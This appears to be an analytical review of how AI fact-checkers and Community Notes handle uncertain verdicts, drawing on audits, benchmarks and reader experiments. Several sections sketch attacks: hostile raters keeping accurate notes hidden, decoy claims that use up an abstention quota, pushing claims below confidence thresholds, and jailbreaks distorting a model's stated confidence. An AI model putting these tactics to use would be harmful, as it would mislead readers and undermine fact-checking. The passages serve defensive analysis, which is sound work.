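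NPR asked three questions about each reply: whether it began with a direct and accurate answer, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. It called a reply a debunk if all three answers were yes, a complete failure if all were no, and "muddled" if they were mixed. It also counted muddled replies as a kind of failure. NPR did not count non-responses separately, so a reply that said only "I can't verify this" would presumably be a complete failure, and one that added a sound warning about the source would be muddled.

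The muddled category also includes replies that affirm the claim first and doubt it later. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. In the sixth paragraph of its reply, Meta AI said it had found no official French or Ukrainian confirmation. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have missed this caveat. Such a reply does not fit well into a count of true, false and uncertain verdicts.

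Search engines can also abstain by showing no AI summary. Google showed summaries for 27 of the 30 questions. Microsoft's Bing showed them for fewer than half, but most of its summaries still failed to debunk the claim.

After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped generating summaries for them. Google said some of its answers had also been updated. It objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" replies gave useful context. If NPR asked the same questions again, the results would probably improve even if the products handled other false claims no better. Auditors therefore need new claims each time, which makes results harder to compare between audits.

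Other tests also find that chatbots answer readily and often make mistakes, though these tests measure different things. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI that put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, but a long answer can contain an error and still reach the right verdict. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites an earlier test in which ChatGPT Search was the only tool to answer all 200 queries. Its answers were completely right on 28% of them and completely wrong on 57%.

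### Nine models and 5,000 claims

Chatbot audits use few claims and no true ones. By contrast, *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 2,967 false and 2,033 true claims in 47 languages, all of which professional fact-checkers had rated. (This is a different team from Qazi, McCrae and Nasir.) The models had no web search and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are more useful for working out how to measure abstention than for judging current products.

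To imitate ordinary users, the researchers followed each claim with "Is this true?", "Is this false?" or "Is this true or false?", in the language of the claim. A fourth version gave the model a professional fact-checker's instructions in English and allowed only the answers "True", "False" and "Other". Two annotators sorted the free-text replies into the same three categories. The table shows each model's coverage of the 5,000 claims.

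| Model | "Is this true?" | "Is this false?" | "Is this true or false?" | Fact-checker's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30% | 37% | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 44% | 42% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 50% | 61% | 37% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 51% | 46% | 49% | 58% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 52% | 52% | 61% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 40% | 67% | 98% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 67% | 65% | 74% | 88% |
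| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 64% | 68% | 76% | 88% |
| o1-preview | – | – | – | 72% |

(These percentages follow from the paper's counts. The researchers tested o1-preview with only one prompt because of its cost.)

GPT-4 abstained more than any other model with every prompt. Mistral-7B decided 40% of the claims with one prompt and 98% with another, even though the prompt that produced 98% told it to answer "True" or "False" only when absolutely certain.

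When the models gave a verdict, the larger ones were more often right. Selective accuracy was 89% for GPT-4o and around 60% for the smallest Llama. Qazi and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their ability. The comparison treats coverage as a measure of confidence, but coverage also depends on how a model phrases its answers. The annotators put any reply containing a word such as "likely" or "probably" under "Other", so "this is likely true" counted as no verdict. A model that often hedges would look less confident than one that doesn't, even if their actual confidence were the same. OpenAI's o1-preview also doesn't fit the pattern, with 84% selective accuracy at 72% coverage.

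The paper's abstention-friendly accuracy counts a reply as successful if it is correct or if the model abstains, so a model that never answered would score 100%. In Chow's terms, this sets *c* at 0. NewsGuard's fail rate sets *c* at 1 because it counts a non-response as a failure.

Intermediate values of *c* are more useful for choosing a model. The paper's account suggests that GPT-4o's selective accuracy of 89% came with the fact-checker's instructions. If so, GPT-4o got about 34% of all the claims right and 4% wrong, and abstained on 62%. With the same instructions, o1-preview got about 61% right and 12% wrong, and abstained on 28%. On these figures, GPT-4o does less harm than o1-preview only if *c* is below about 0.22.

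Qazi and colleagues also report that the models abstained more often on false claims than on true ones. They suggest that conflicting information about debunked claims makes models hesitate. They rule out an imbalance in the data because, they say, true and false claims were evenly distributed, but by the paper's own count 59% of the claims were false. A model that abstained at random would therefore also abstain on more false claims than true ones. Showing a real difference would require separate abstention rates for true and false claims.

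### Who gets no verdict

Coverage varied much more by language than selective accuracy did. On average across the three everyday prompts, eight models gave a clear verdict on 67% of English claims, 58% of Portuguese, 46% of Spanish and 30% of Hindi. GPT-4 decided only 19% of the Hindi claims. Selective accuracy was lower for Portuguese and Hindi than for English, but by no more than 4.3 percentage points.

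In this test, a Hindi speaker was less than half as likely as an English speaker to get a verdict. The claims were not translations of one another, so some of the gap may come from their subjects. Annotators also read the non-English replies in machine translation, which could have added or removed a hedge.

A similar gap appeared between regions. The researchers compared 1,000 claims relevant to the Global North, roughly the richer countries, with 1,000 relevant to the Global South. GPT-4o decided 509 of the northern claims and 224 of the southern ones. Its selective accuracy was 3.9% lower on the southern claims, a difference that could be due to chance. Mistral-7B decided nearly all the claims in both groups, 984 northern and 979 southern. For five other models, selective accuracy was 6.2% to 12.1% lower on the southern claims, so their users in the Global South received less reliable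 verdicts.

GPT-4o scored higher on the southern claims by abstention-friendly accuracy because it answered less than half as often and so made fewer errors. A service that monitored only that score would see an improvement even though its users had lost most of their answers. Reporting coverage for each language and region would reveal the problem.

When chatbots can search the web, the language of the prompt may affect how often they make false claims more than how often they fail to answer. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, audited ten chatbots in seven languages and found more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. In Russian and Chinese, the chatbots made false claims or gave no answer more than 50% of the time. The two studies used different models and claims, so web search is only one possible reason their results differ.

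### An uncertain label outside the score

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* also allowed abstention in its test of 15 models on PolitiFact claims. The models had to reproduce the site's rating, one of six from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "not enough information" (NEI). The main results cover 6,137 claims.

Without extra evidence, the standard models had macro-F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3. These scores don't measure how often the models abstained, because the researchers left "not enough information" (NEI) out of the calculation and analysed its use separately.

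Leaving a label out of an F1 score can mean either counting abstentions as missed claims or excluding the abstained claims. Suppose a model rates half the claims in every category correctly and answers NEI to the rest. Under the first method, it has perfect precision but finds only half of each category, so its F1 is 0.67. Under the second, its F1 is 1. A low score could therefore reflect many wrong ratings or, under the first method, many abstentions. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary for general readers, describes the six ratings but not the option to abstain.

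The highest score rose to 0.90 when the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that found the right summary could copy the answer. This is a realistic way to handle claims that fact-checkers have already covered, but it doesn't show what a model would do with a new rumour, which has no such article and may call for an uncertain answer. Web search could in principle have found the published fact-checks, but it gave only moderate gains, and Google's models rarely cited relevant pages.

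### Community Notes and the verdict that never appears

On the social network X, disputes over a post often remain without a verdict. In X's Community Notes system, users write notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate the notes. Every note starts with the status "needs more ratings". X shows a note publicly under the post only if an algorithm changes its status to "helpful", which doesn't happen for most notes.

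The algorithm looks for approval from people who usually disagree. At its core is a model that predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n*:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the overall average, and *i*ᵤ is higher for users who rate generously. The product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is the part of the rating that comes from a match between the user's viewpoint and the note's. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's appeal across viewpoints, and the note becomes "helpful" only if *i*ₙ is high enough. A note that one side likes and the other dislikes has a large *f*ₙ but a modest *i*ₙ, so its status does not change.

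"Needs more ratings" is a status of the note, not a judgement that the post is uncertain. It can mean that few people have rated the note or that many have rated it and disagree. The public can't tell which is true, or even that a note exists, because the post looks the same as one that nobody has questioned.

Someone who wants to keep a correction off a post only has to keep the note in its starting status. A simplified rule with invented numbers shows why this may be easy. Suppose a note becomes "helpful" if at least 70% of the raters in each of two camps approve of it, and "not helpful" if fewer than 30% in each camp do. Twenty people in each camp have rated an accurate note, and 16 in each camp approve. If three hostile raters pass as members of one camp and vote against the note, approval in that camp falls to 16 of 23, just under 70%, and the note stays hidden. Getting it marked "not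 helpful" would take 34 hostile raters in each camp.

The real algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings and can discount unreliable raters, so the actual numbers would differ. Attackers would also need a rating history that places them in the right camp. But requiring agreement across camps, which makes it hard for one side to publish a misleading note, also lets either side block an accurate one.

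## How readers and human reviewers respond to an uncertain verdict

People who read an uncertain verdict from a chatbot may come to believe the claim more or less than before, whereas a Community Note that stays hidden can't change anyone's view of a post. Some services also pass uncertain claims to a human reviewer, who may be slow or make mistakes. So *c*, the harm of an abstention as a fraction of the harm of an error, depends on what readers and reviewers do after the system abstains.

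### Headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with 2,159 people in the United States. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each one, some could click to reveal it, and some saw fact-checks written by people.

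ChatGPT answered in free text, which the researchers sorted into three verdicts.

| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

ChatGPT gave a decisive verdict on 25 of the 40 headlines and was right on 21 of those 25, a selective accuracy of 84%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses the data and reports an accuracy of 52% because it counts "unsure" as wrong.

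Seeing ChatGPT's assessments did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT labeled uncertain rose by 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 16.4), and willingness to share them rose by 9.8 points. Belief in the four true headlines that it labeled false fell by 12.8 points (6.9 to 18.7). DeVerna and colleagues had not planned this breakdown in advance. The results for uncertain verdicts also come from only two headlines, so recruiting more people would not show whether other uncertain verdicts have the same effect.

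The wording of ChatGPT's unsure replies may have contributed. They often said that the story was possible but that ChatGPT had no information about it, which a reader could take as mild support. The mix of verdicts may also have mattered. ChatGPT called 22 headlines false and only three true, so "unsure" was a relatively favorable verdict. Participants also had to answer yes or no, even if ChatGPT had left them undecided.

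The human-written fact-checks improved discernment by 18 points, mainly by raising belief in true headlines. But each began with a clear, correct verdict, whereas ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines. The improvement may therefore have come from the correct verdicts rather than from human authorship. The researchers also collected these responses about a year after the control group's, so this comparison is weaker than the others. Prompts that forced ChatGPT to answer true or false did not improve its overall accuracy, so removing the uncertain option would not have closed the gap with the human-written fact-checks.

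When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, people who chose to open its assessment were 28 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than people who did not. The difference was 29 points for false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. Both differences probably reflect who chooses to open fact-checks rather than the effect of reading them.

In PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, DeVerna calls the tested version, ChatGPT 3.5, "now outdated" and says that other models might give different results.

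### A newer chatbot that says "Unverifiable"

A smaller test with a newer model found the opposite effect on false headlines. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans in total. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. The chatbot used GPT-5.1 with web search and began each reply with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". The researchers gave it a left-leaning or right-leaning slant, which made little difference to the results. Participants used both versions in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

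The table shows the average change in trust after each kind of verdict.

| Headlines | Correct verdict | "Unverifiable" | Wrong verdict | Implied *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, first experiment | +0.93 | −0.63 | −0.96 | 0.83 |
| True, second experiment | +1.09 | +0.19 | −1.02 | 0.43 |
| False, first experiment | −0.78 | −0.49 | +0.45 | 0.24 |
| False, second experiment | −0.85 | −0.66 | +0.27 | 0.17 |

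The last column, which is not in the paper, is the difference between the effects of a correct and an unverifiable verdict, divided by the difference between the effects of a correct and a wrong verdict. For true headlines in the first experiment, that is (0.93 + 0.63)/(0.93 + 0.96), or 0.83.

Labeling a false headline "Unverifiable" lowered trust in it by 63% to 78% as much as correctly labeling it "False" did. Treating "Unverifiable" as a weak "False" does readers little harm when a headline is false, but it leads them to distrust true ones. However, trust in true headlines fell after an "Unverifiable" label in the first experiment and rose slightly in the second.

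These values of *c* are rough. The chatbot gave correct verdicts 80% to 91% of the time, so wrong and unverifiable verdicts together made up at most a fifth of all verdicts. Some of the changes after "Unverifiable" were not statistically significant. The researchers also did not assign verdicts at random, so the headlines the chatbot could not verify may have differed from the rest in how much trust in them could change.

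He, Horne and Nevo used a different model, wording and method, so their study is not a strict replication of the earlier experiment. The mix of verdicts may be one reason the results conflict. Their chatbot called roughly half of the headlines true, so "Unverifiable" was a worse result than many headlines received. An experiment could test this explanation by showing the same uncertain verdict among mostly "true" verdicts and then among mostly "false" ones.

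### Hedging, certainty scores and explanations

A system can also express doubt while still giving an answer. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. The responses varied in detail and in tone, which was hedged, neutral or emphatic. Detailed responses in a neutral tone changed beliefs the most. Hedged responses made people more likely to move away from the AI's position.

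Some participants moved against the AI's position because they misunderstood it. About 19% of all responses moved against the AI's actual position, but only 12% moved against the position participants thought it had taken. A hedge can therefore leave a reader unsure which verdict the system gave.

The AI was always right on the factual claims, so this part of the experiment could measure only the drawbacks of hedging, not the errors it might prevent. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers.

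In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers to judge eight claims each with the help of a system that gave a true-or-false verdict and a certainty score. Some of the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and score. Everyone could open two evidence documents.

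Participants chose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research", so they too had an uncertain option. In a pilot, the researchers had asked for "true" or "false" instead, but people mostly read the evidence and ignored the AI.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
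| Appropriate decisions | 70% | 68% | 69% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

(The third row is the average of the share who used correct predictions and the share who did not use wrong ones.)

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the predictions (*p* = 0.164) or on their confidence or trust. People without an explanation opened more of the evidence, which may have made up for having less to read. The researchers designed the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed small ones.

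People relied more on predictions with high certainty scores, using 63% of them compared with 47% of those with low scores. But the researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty predictions were wrong as often as low-certainty ones, so the score gave no information about which predictions were right.

The certainty score was also easy to misread. In one example, the system called a claim false with 31% certainty. The score was calculated from the entropy of the model's probabilities for three labels, a measure of how evenly they are spread. It can't have been the probability that "false" was right, because the likeliest of three labels always has a probability of at least 33%. A reader who took it for that probability might conclude that the claim was probably true.

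Participants used the evidence more than any other source of information, saying they had used it in 68% of their decisions, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues note that far fewer people clicked on sources in earlier studies, which linked to outside pages instead of putting the documents in the same window. Even so, participants accepted more than a third of the wrong predictions, so giving reviewers the evidence does not guarantee a correct decision.

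### When the review queue is full

Human review can reduce the harm of an abstention, but only if reviewers have time to check the claim. In a hypothetical example, a service checks 1,000 claims a day, and its reviewers can handle 100. An abstention does a tenth as much harm as an error if someone reviews the claim that day, and as much harm as an error if nobody does.

| Uncertain verdicts per day | Reviewed that day | Not reviewed that day | Average *c* | Backlog after 30 days |
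|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 0.10 | None |
| 120 | 100 | 20 | 0.25 | 600 claims |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 0.40 | 1,500 claims |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.55 | 3,000 claims |

Even a small rise in the abstention rate, from 8% to 12%, leaves reviewers with a backlog of six days' work after a month. An attacker could cause that rise by pushing 40 extra claims a day below the confidence threshold.

The average also understates the loss from the next abstention. Once the reviewers are fully occupied, each additional uncertain claim either goes unreviewed or displaces another, so its *c* is 1 even while the average is still 0.25. Under Chow's rule, the system should then decide that claim itself.

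A reviewer's mistakes also raise *c*. If the reviewer's time and the delay together do 10% as much harm as an error, and the reviewer gets 15% of the claims wrong, *c* is 0.25 even when no other claims are waiting.

### Withholding a prediction or showing it with a warning

When a service sends a claim to a human reviewer because its verdict is too uncertain to publish, it must decide whether to show the reviewer that verdict. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies. Selective abstention hides an uncertain prediction from the reviewer, while selective friction shows it with a yellow flag. Either policy applies when the entropy of the prediction reaches a threshold. For a true-or-false judge, a threshold of 0.47 bits would affect verdicts to which the judge assigns a probability of about 0.90 or less.

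Sargeant and colleagues' case for friction is mainly legal and concerns decisions about credit and reoffending in the United Kingdom. Models are often less certain about groups that are under-represented in their training data. Abstention, or withholding uncertain predictions, therefore sends more people from those groups into a separate process, which may be slower and less consistent. Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that looks neutral can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that abstention is hard to justify when a less restrictive alternative exists. A flag is less restrictive because it keeps everyone in the same process and preserves whatever information the prediction contains.

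According to the paper, it is unclear whether flagging uncertain predictions improves decisions. Reviewers may follow the prediction despite the warning, or stop noticing warnings that appear too often. They may also overrule a favourable prediction because of their own prejudice. In lending research the paper cites, most human overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged.

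The concern about unequal treatment applies to fact-checking, where chatbots gave far fewer verdicts on Hindi claims than on English ones. The case against unaided reviewers is weaker in fact-checking, because a fact-checker can often find another document or call a witness, while a loan officer can't look up whether an applicant will default.

Experiments in other fields give mixed support to withholding uncertain verdicts. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) used wildlife conservation data and found that people were significantly more accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred to them but could not see its prediction. This is evidence against showing a prediction and flagging it as uncertain, since seeing it may influence people even when they know it is doubtful.

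Clinicians responded less well in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Withholding predictions partly offset the harm done by an inaccurate AI, but clinicians then missed more conditions that needed treatment than they did without AI. They had confirmed beforehand that a missing prediction meant no opinion either way. But the AI still showed predictions for other conditions, so some clinicians may have read a blank as "not present". Readers could make a similar mistake on a platform that labels only some false posts. He, Horne and Nevo cite earlier work in which people took unlabelled false content to be true.

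The experiment by Warren and colleagues comes closest to testing a flag in fact-checking, because it sometimes showed the verdict with a low certainty score. But it never withheld the verdict, so it can't show whether flagging or withholding leads to better decisions.

### Who bears the cost

An abstention can harm different people depending on whether the claim is true, which a single value of *c* doesn't show. If readers treat "unverifiable" as a weak "false", most of the harm falls on people who published or needed an accurate report. On a platform that only warns about false posts, abstaining on a false claim is as bad as calling it true and harms the people who see the post, while abstaining on a true claim does almost no harm.

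The decision rule can use separate costs, *c*ₜ for abstaining on a true claim and *c*ᶠ for abstaining on a false one. If the judge gives the claim a probability *p* of being true, the expected cost of abstaining is:

*p*·*c*ₜ + (1 − *p*)·*c*ᶠ

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the expected harm is 1 − *p* for answering "true" and *p* for answering "false". Abstaining can be the least harmful choice only if *c*ₜ and *c*ᶠ add up to less than 1. On the warning-only platform, they add up to about 1, so an uncertain verdict brings no benefit unless someone reviews the claim.

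The two experiments by He, Horne and Nevo lead to opposite policies under this rule. In the first, the two costs add up to 1.07, so the system should never abstain. In the second, they add up to 0.60, so it should abstain when the probability that a claim is true is between about 23% and 66%. The difference comes mainly from how readers reacted to "Unverifiable" on true headlines, which is the least consistent result in the study.

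## Ways to limit the uncertain verdict, and how they have been tested

Since experiments on readers have not settled how much harm an uncertain verdict does, an operator may prefer to restrict the option instead of removing it. Ways to do this include attaching a probability to a forced verdict and correcting replies that contradict themselves. Researchers have tested most of these methods without an attacker, so predictions of how they would respond to an attack rest largely on reasoning.

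### A forced verdict with a probability attached

A system can always answer true or false and publish its confidence, such as "false, 81%". Each user can then apply Chow's rule with their own costs. In the earlier log-odds example, an attack that shifts the judge by 1.5 lowers its confidence in "false" from 95% to 81%. A system with a threshold of 0.90 would answer "uncertain", but with the published confidence, readers can still see that the claim is probably false.

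A confidence score helps only if it matches how often the judge is right, and the confidence language models state in words often doesn't. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on three fact-checking datasets. GPT-4o-mini's gap on HoVer was 39 percentage points. With a gap that size, a model that always stated 95% confidence would be right on only about 56% of claims.

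Wang and colleagues replaced the model's stated confidence with one calculated from two signals, certainty and consistency. Certainty is the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false". Consistency is measured by asking the model to explain the claim once as if it were true and once as if it were false, then checking whether the explanations contradict each other. For example, a model that has learned that Canberra is Australia's capital will name Canberra even when told to assume that the capital is Sydney, so its explanations agree. Combining the signals cut the gap on HoVer to 21 points, and the gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SciFact from 24 points to 13.

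The certainty formula could hide doubt because it gives the maximum score of 1 whenever the model's two most likely words mean the same verdict. Suppose the model assigns 35% probability to "True", 25% to "true", 22% to "False" and 18% to "false". The total is then 60% for true and 40% for false, a difference of only 0.20, but the formula returns 1.

In the medical-record audit by Chatrath and colleagues, calibration error ranged from 5 to 26 points across 16 systems. The three worst systems all used Google's Gemini models, which produced only a few distinct confidence values. Even a perfect calibration score wouldn't guarantee that readers could tell which verdicts to doubt, because a judge that is right 75% of the time could get a perfect score by attaching "75%" to every verdict.

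An attacker can also target the model's stated confidence. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that altered inputs and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, can seriously distort it. Most of the defences it tested did not work or made the problem worse. Publishing an exact probability also helps anyone testing different wordings of a claim, because a fall from 95% to 91% shows that a change is working even though the verdict is still "false". Rounding the published figure would remove some of that feedback. If a platform shows warnings only above 90% confidence, it has in effect brought back the uncertain option, because claims judged false with less confidence get no warning.

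### A threshold or a quota

A threshold applies to each claim separately, so it does not limit the total number of abstentions. A quota caps that number. If a service may abstain on at most five claims in every 100, and an attack makes 20 of them doubtful, the service can abstain on the five it is least sure of but has to decide the other 15.

That is an improvement only if the service gets few enough of the 15 wrong. Let *w* be the share of wrong verdicts among them and *c* the harm of an abstention relative to that of an error. If a threshold lets the service abstain on all 20, the total harm is 20*c*. Under the quota it is 5*c* + 15*w*, which is lower only if *w* is below *c*.

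| Share of the 15 forced verdicts that are wrong | Errors under the quota | The quota is better if *c* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 6 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 10.5 | 0.70 |

A quota therefore works best when an attacker can only make the evidence less clear and the judge still favors the correct verdict, and worst when planted evidence makes the judge favor the wrong one.

An attacker can also use up the quota on purpose. For example, the judge might be 56% confident that a rumour nobody can confirm is true. The attacker submits five decoy claims on which the judge will be only 50% to 53% confident. Because the judge is less confident about the decoys, they take all five abstentions, and the service has to certify the rumour. If the service answers claims as they arrive, it can't compare them, so the attacker only needs to submit the decoys early in the day. Separate quotas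 for each user would make this harder, but the attacker could get around them by opening more accounts.

None of the studies discussed so far tested a quota under attack. The closest is the biomedical test by Abdaljalil and colleagues, in which withholding a fixed share of answers made the remaining answers less accurate. A quota has the same weakness because it also uses confidence to choose which claims to leave undecided.

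A cap can serve as an alarm instead of a limit. If doubtful claims normally arrive independently at a rate of five per 100, the chance of 20 or more in a batch of 100 is less than one in a million. The operator could then investigate the rise without publishing guesses on the 15 claims above the usual five. Breaking news would also set off the alarm, because it produces many doubtful claims at once.

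### More searching before the system may abstain

An uncertain verdict sometimes means only that the search stopped too soon, so a system can require more searching before it accepts one. Wang and colleagues built their two confidence signals into such a system, which decides for each claim how hard to search.

| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answers from memory without searching |
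| High | Low | Searches for the points on which its explanations contradict each other most |
| Low | High | Works out what information is missing, then searches for it |
| Low | Low | Searches repeatedly, reviewing the evidence after each round |

They compared it with FIRE, a fact-checker that uses the model's stated confidence to decide whether to search. The table gives the F1 scores with GPT-4o on true and false claims. FELMWK is a collection of claims about world knowledge.

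| Dataset | True claims: FIRE | True claims: new system | False claims: FIRE | False claims: new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| FELMWK | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| HoVer | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Across five language models, the new system scored higher in 27 of 30 such comparisons. Wang and colleagues write that the gains were most consistent on false claims, but all three losses were on false claims. The scores don't show how often either system abstained. An unnecessary abstention and a wrong verdict both lower F1 on true and false claims, so the improvement could come from fewer unnecessary abstentions or fewer wrong verdicts.

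It is also unclear from the results which search works best when certainty is low but consistency is high. In the paper's table, the targeted search did better on two of the three datasets, but according to the text, the broad, repeated search did better on all three.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* tested a more direct version of the idea. After each search, the model had to say whether the packet was sufficient and, if not, which fact was missing. It could then search again, up to three rounds in total. When the researchers searched the full collections and kept one copy of the model running throughout, the method corrected seven of 293 verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The method also took more than twice as many model calls.

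Giving the model full control of its searches did not reduce lost verdicts. On the 714 fresh Wikipedia claims, it correctly judged 297 of the 476 true or false claims, compared with 331 after a single search, even though it made almost nine model calls per claim. It did better on claims labelled "not enough information" (NEI), but its overall accuracy was 1.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

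How the system repeats a search may matter more than how often it does so. *AgentKGV* (2026), which checks facts stored as a subject, a relation and an object, lets the model choose which of these parts to include in each query. A query that is too broad finds pages that mention the subject but not the fact, while one that is too specific finds nothing if the source uses different wording.

It also matters whether confidence picks out the right claims for extra searching. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026), a study of question answering, includes a useful control. It compares the results of searching on questions where the model's confidence is low with those of searching on the same number of questions chosen at random. If both do equally well, the benefit comes from searching more and not from the confidence score.

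Extra searching could defeat an attacker who causes abstentions by hiding one source or planting one misleading page. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding more passages with the correct answer almost eliminated forced refusals. But every further search is another chance to retrieve a planted page, and an attacker can raise the operator's costs by submitting many claims that need repeated searches. Against the system by Wang and colleagues, the attacker could also word a false claim so that the model has high confidence in it. The system would then answer from memory without retrieving the evidence against the claim.

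### A second classifier for true or false

Another approach is to follow a three-way classifier with one that can only choose "supported" or "refuted". *SemViQA* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checker for Vietnamese, does this, but it does not limit abstention because an NEI verdict from the first classifier is final. Otherwise, the second classifier also classifies the claim, and the system uses whichever verdict has the higher probability.

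This comparison favours the second classifier, because the first splits its probability among three labels. Suppose the first gives "supported" 45%, NEI 30% and "refuted" 25%, and the second gives "refuted" 55%. The system answers "refuted", since 55% is more than 45%. But if NEI is excluded, the first classifier's probability for "supported" rises to 0.45/0.70, or 64%, which is higher than the second's 55% for "refuted".

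SemViQA won a Vietnamese fact-checking competition with 78.97% on a score that requires both the verdict and the evidence to be right. It scored 82.54% on verdicts alone, and two of the next four teams did better, with 84.76% and 83.71%. The comparisons with simpler systems changed both the evidence search and the classifier, so they don't show what the second step contributes.

To limit abstention, SemViQA's second classifier would have to review NEI verdicts and overturn one only when its confidence was high enough. Without that condition, its accuracy might be similar to that in the forced rerun by Ling and colleagues, whose models got 66% of the abandoned logic problems right. At present, an attacker who wants an uncertain verdict has to fool only the first classifier, because the second never receives claims marked NEI. With a review step, the attacker would also have to keep the second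 classifier's confidence too low to overturn the verdict. However, the review would help an attacker who wants a wrong verdict, because the second classifier could give one on a claim that would otherwise have stayed NEI.

### An abstention that must name its reason

CliniCARE-Bench, Chatrath and colleagues' audit of hospital records, requires systems to state whether they abstained because of missing data or medical ambiguity. The distinction is useful because more records could settle a case with missing data, while only an expert's interpretation could settle an ambiguous one.

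The 16 systems gave an unwarranted yes or no on 21.3% to 55.3% of the uncertain cases, and abstained unnecessarily on 7.3% to 16.5% of the others. The published rates are consistent with 150 uncertain cases and 600 with a definite answer, so it is possible to estimate the number of each kind of error.

| System | Over-commitment rate | Over-abstention rate | Unwarranted verdicts | Unnecessary abstentions |
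|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 11.2% | 32 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0% | 10.5% | 48 | 63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.7% | 7.7% | 58 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 16.5% | 59 | 99 |
| MiniMax M3 | 55.3% | 10.5% | 83 | 63 |

Although all 16 systems had a higher over-commitment rate, seven of them made more unnecessary abstentions than unwarranted verdicts.

The stated reasons were often wrong. When a system answered that data were missing, its answer matched the reference verdict only 46% to 67% of the time, depending on the system. When it answered that the case was medically ambiguous, the match rate was 26% to 65%. People don't find these distinctions easy either. Two clinicians who reviewed the same 25 cases agreed on 80% of the verdicts.

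One case concerned a patient with liver disease and fluid in the abdomen. The record contained no test of the fluid, so nobody could confirm or rule out an infection, and the reference verdict was "missing data". Thirteen of the 16 systems answered yes or no, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that an important possibility had not been investigated, then answered "no". The other three systems gave the correct verdict but had completed none of the five steps that the clinicians required for a sound investigation.

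A correct reason can therefore come from a poor search. The benchmark's logs can help catch this because they record whether a system consulted each source that the question required. A properly directed query counts even if it returns nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest over-commitment rate, but it consulted only 69% of the required sources, while the other systems consulted 81% to 90%. A fact-checker could use the same check and reject "evidence missing" as a reason unless the log shows that the system searched where the evidence should have been.

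The study had no version with a single uncertain option, so it can't show whether asking for a reason makes systems abstain less. It also audited medical records, where the relevant sources are known in advance. For a claim on the internet, the operator would first have to decide where evidence should appear.

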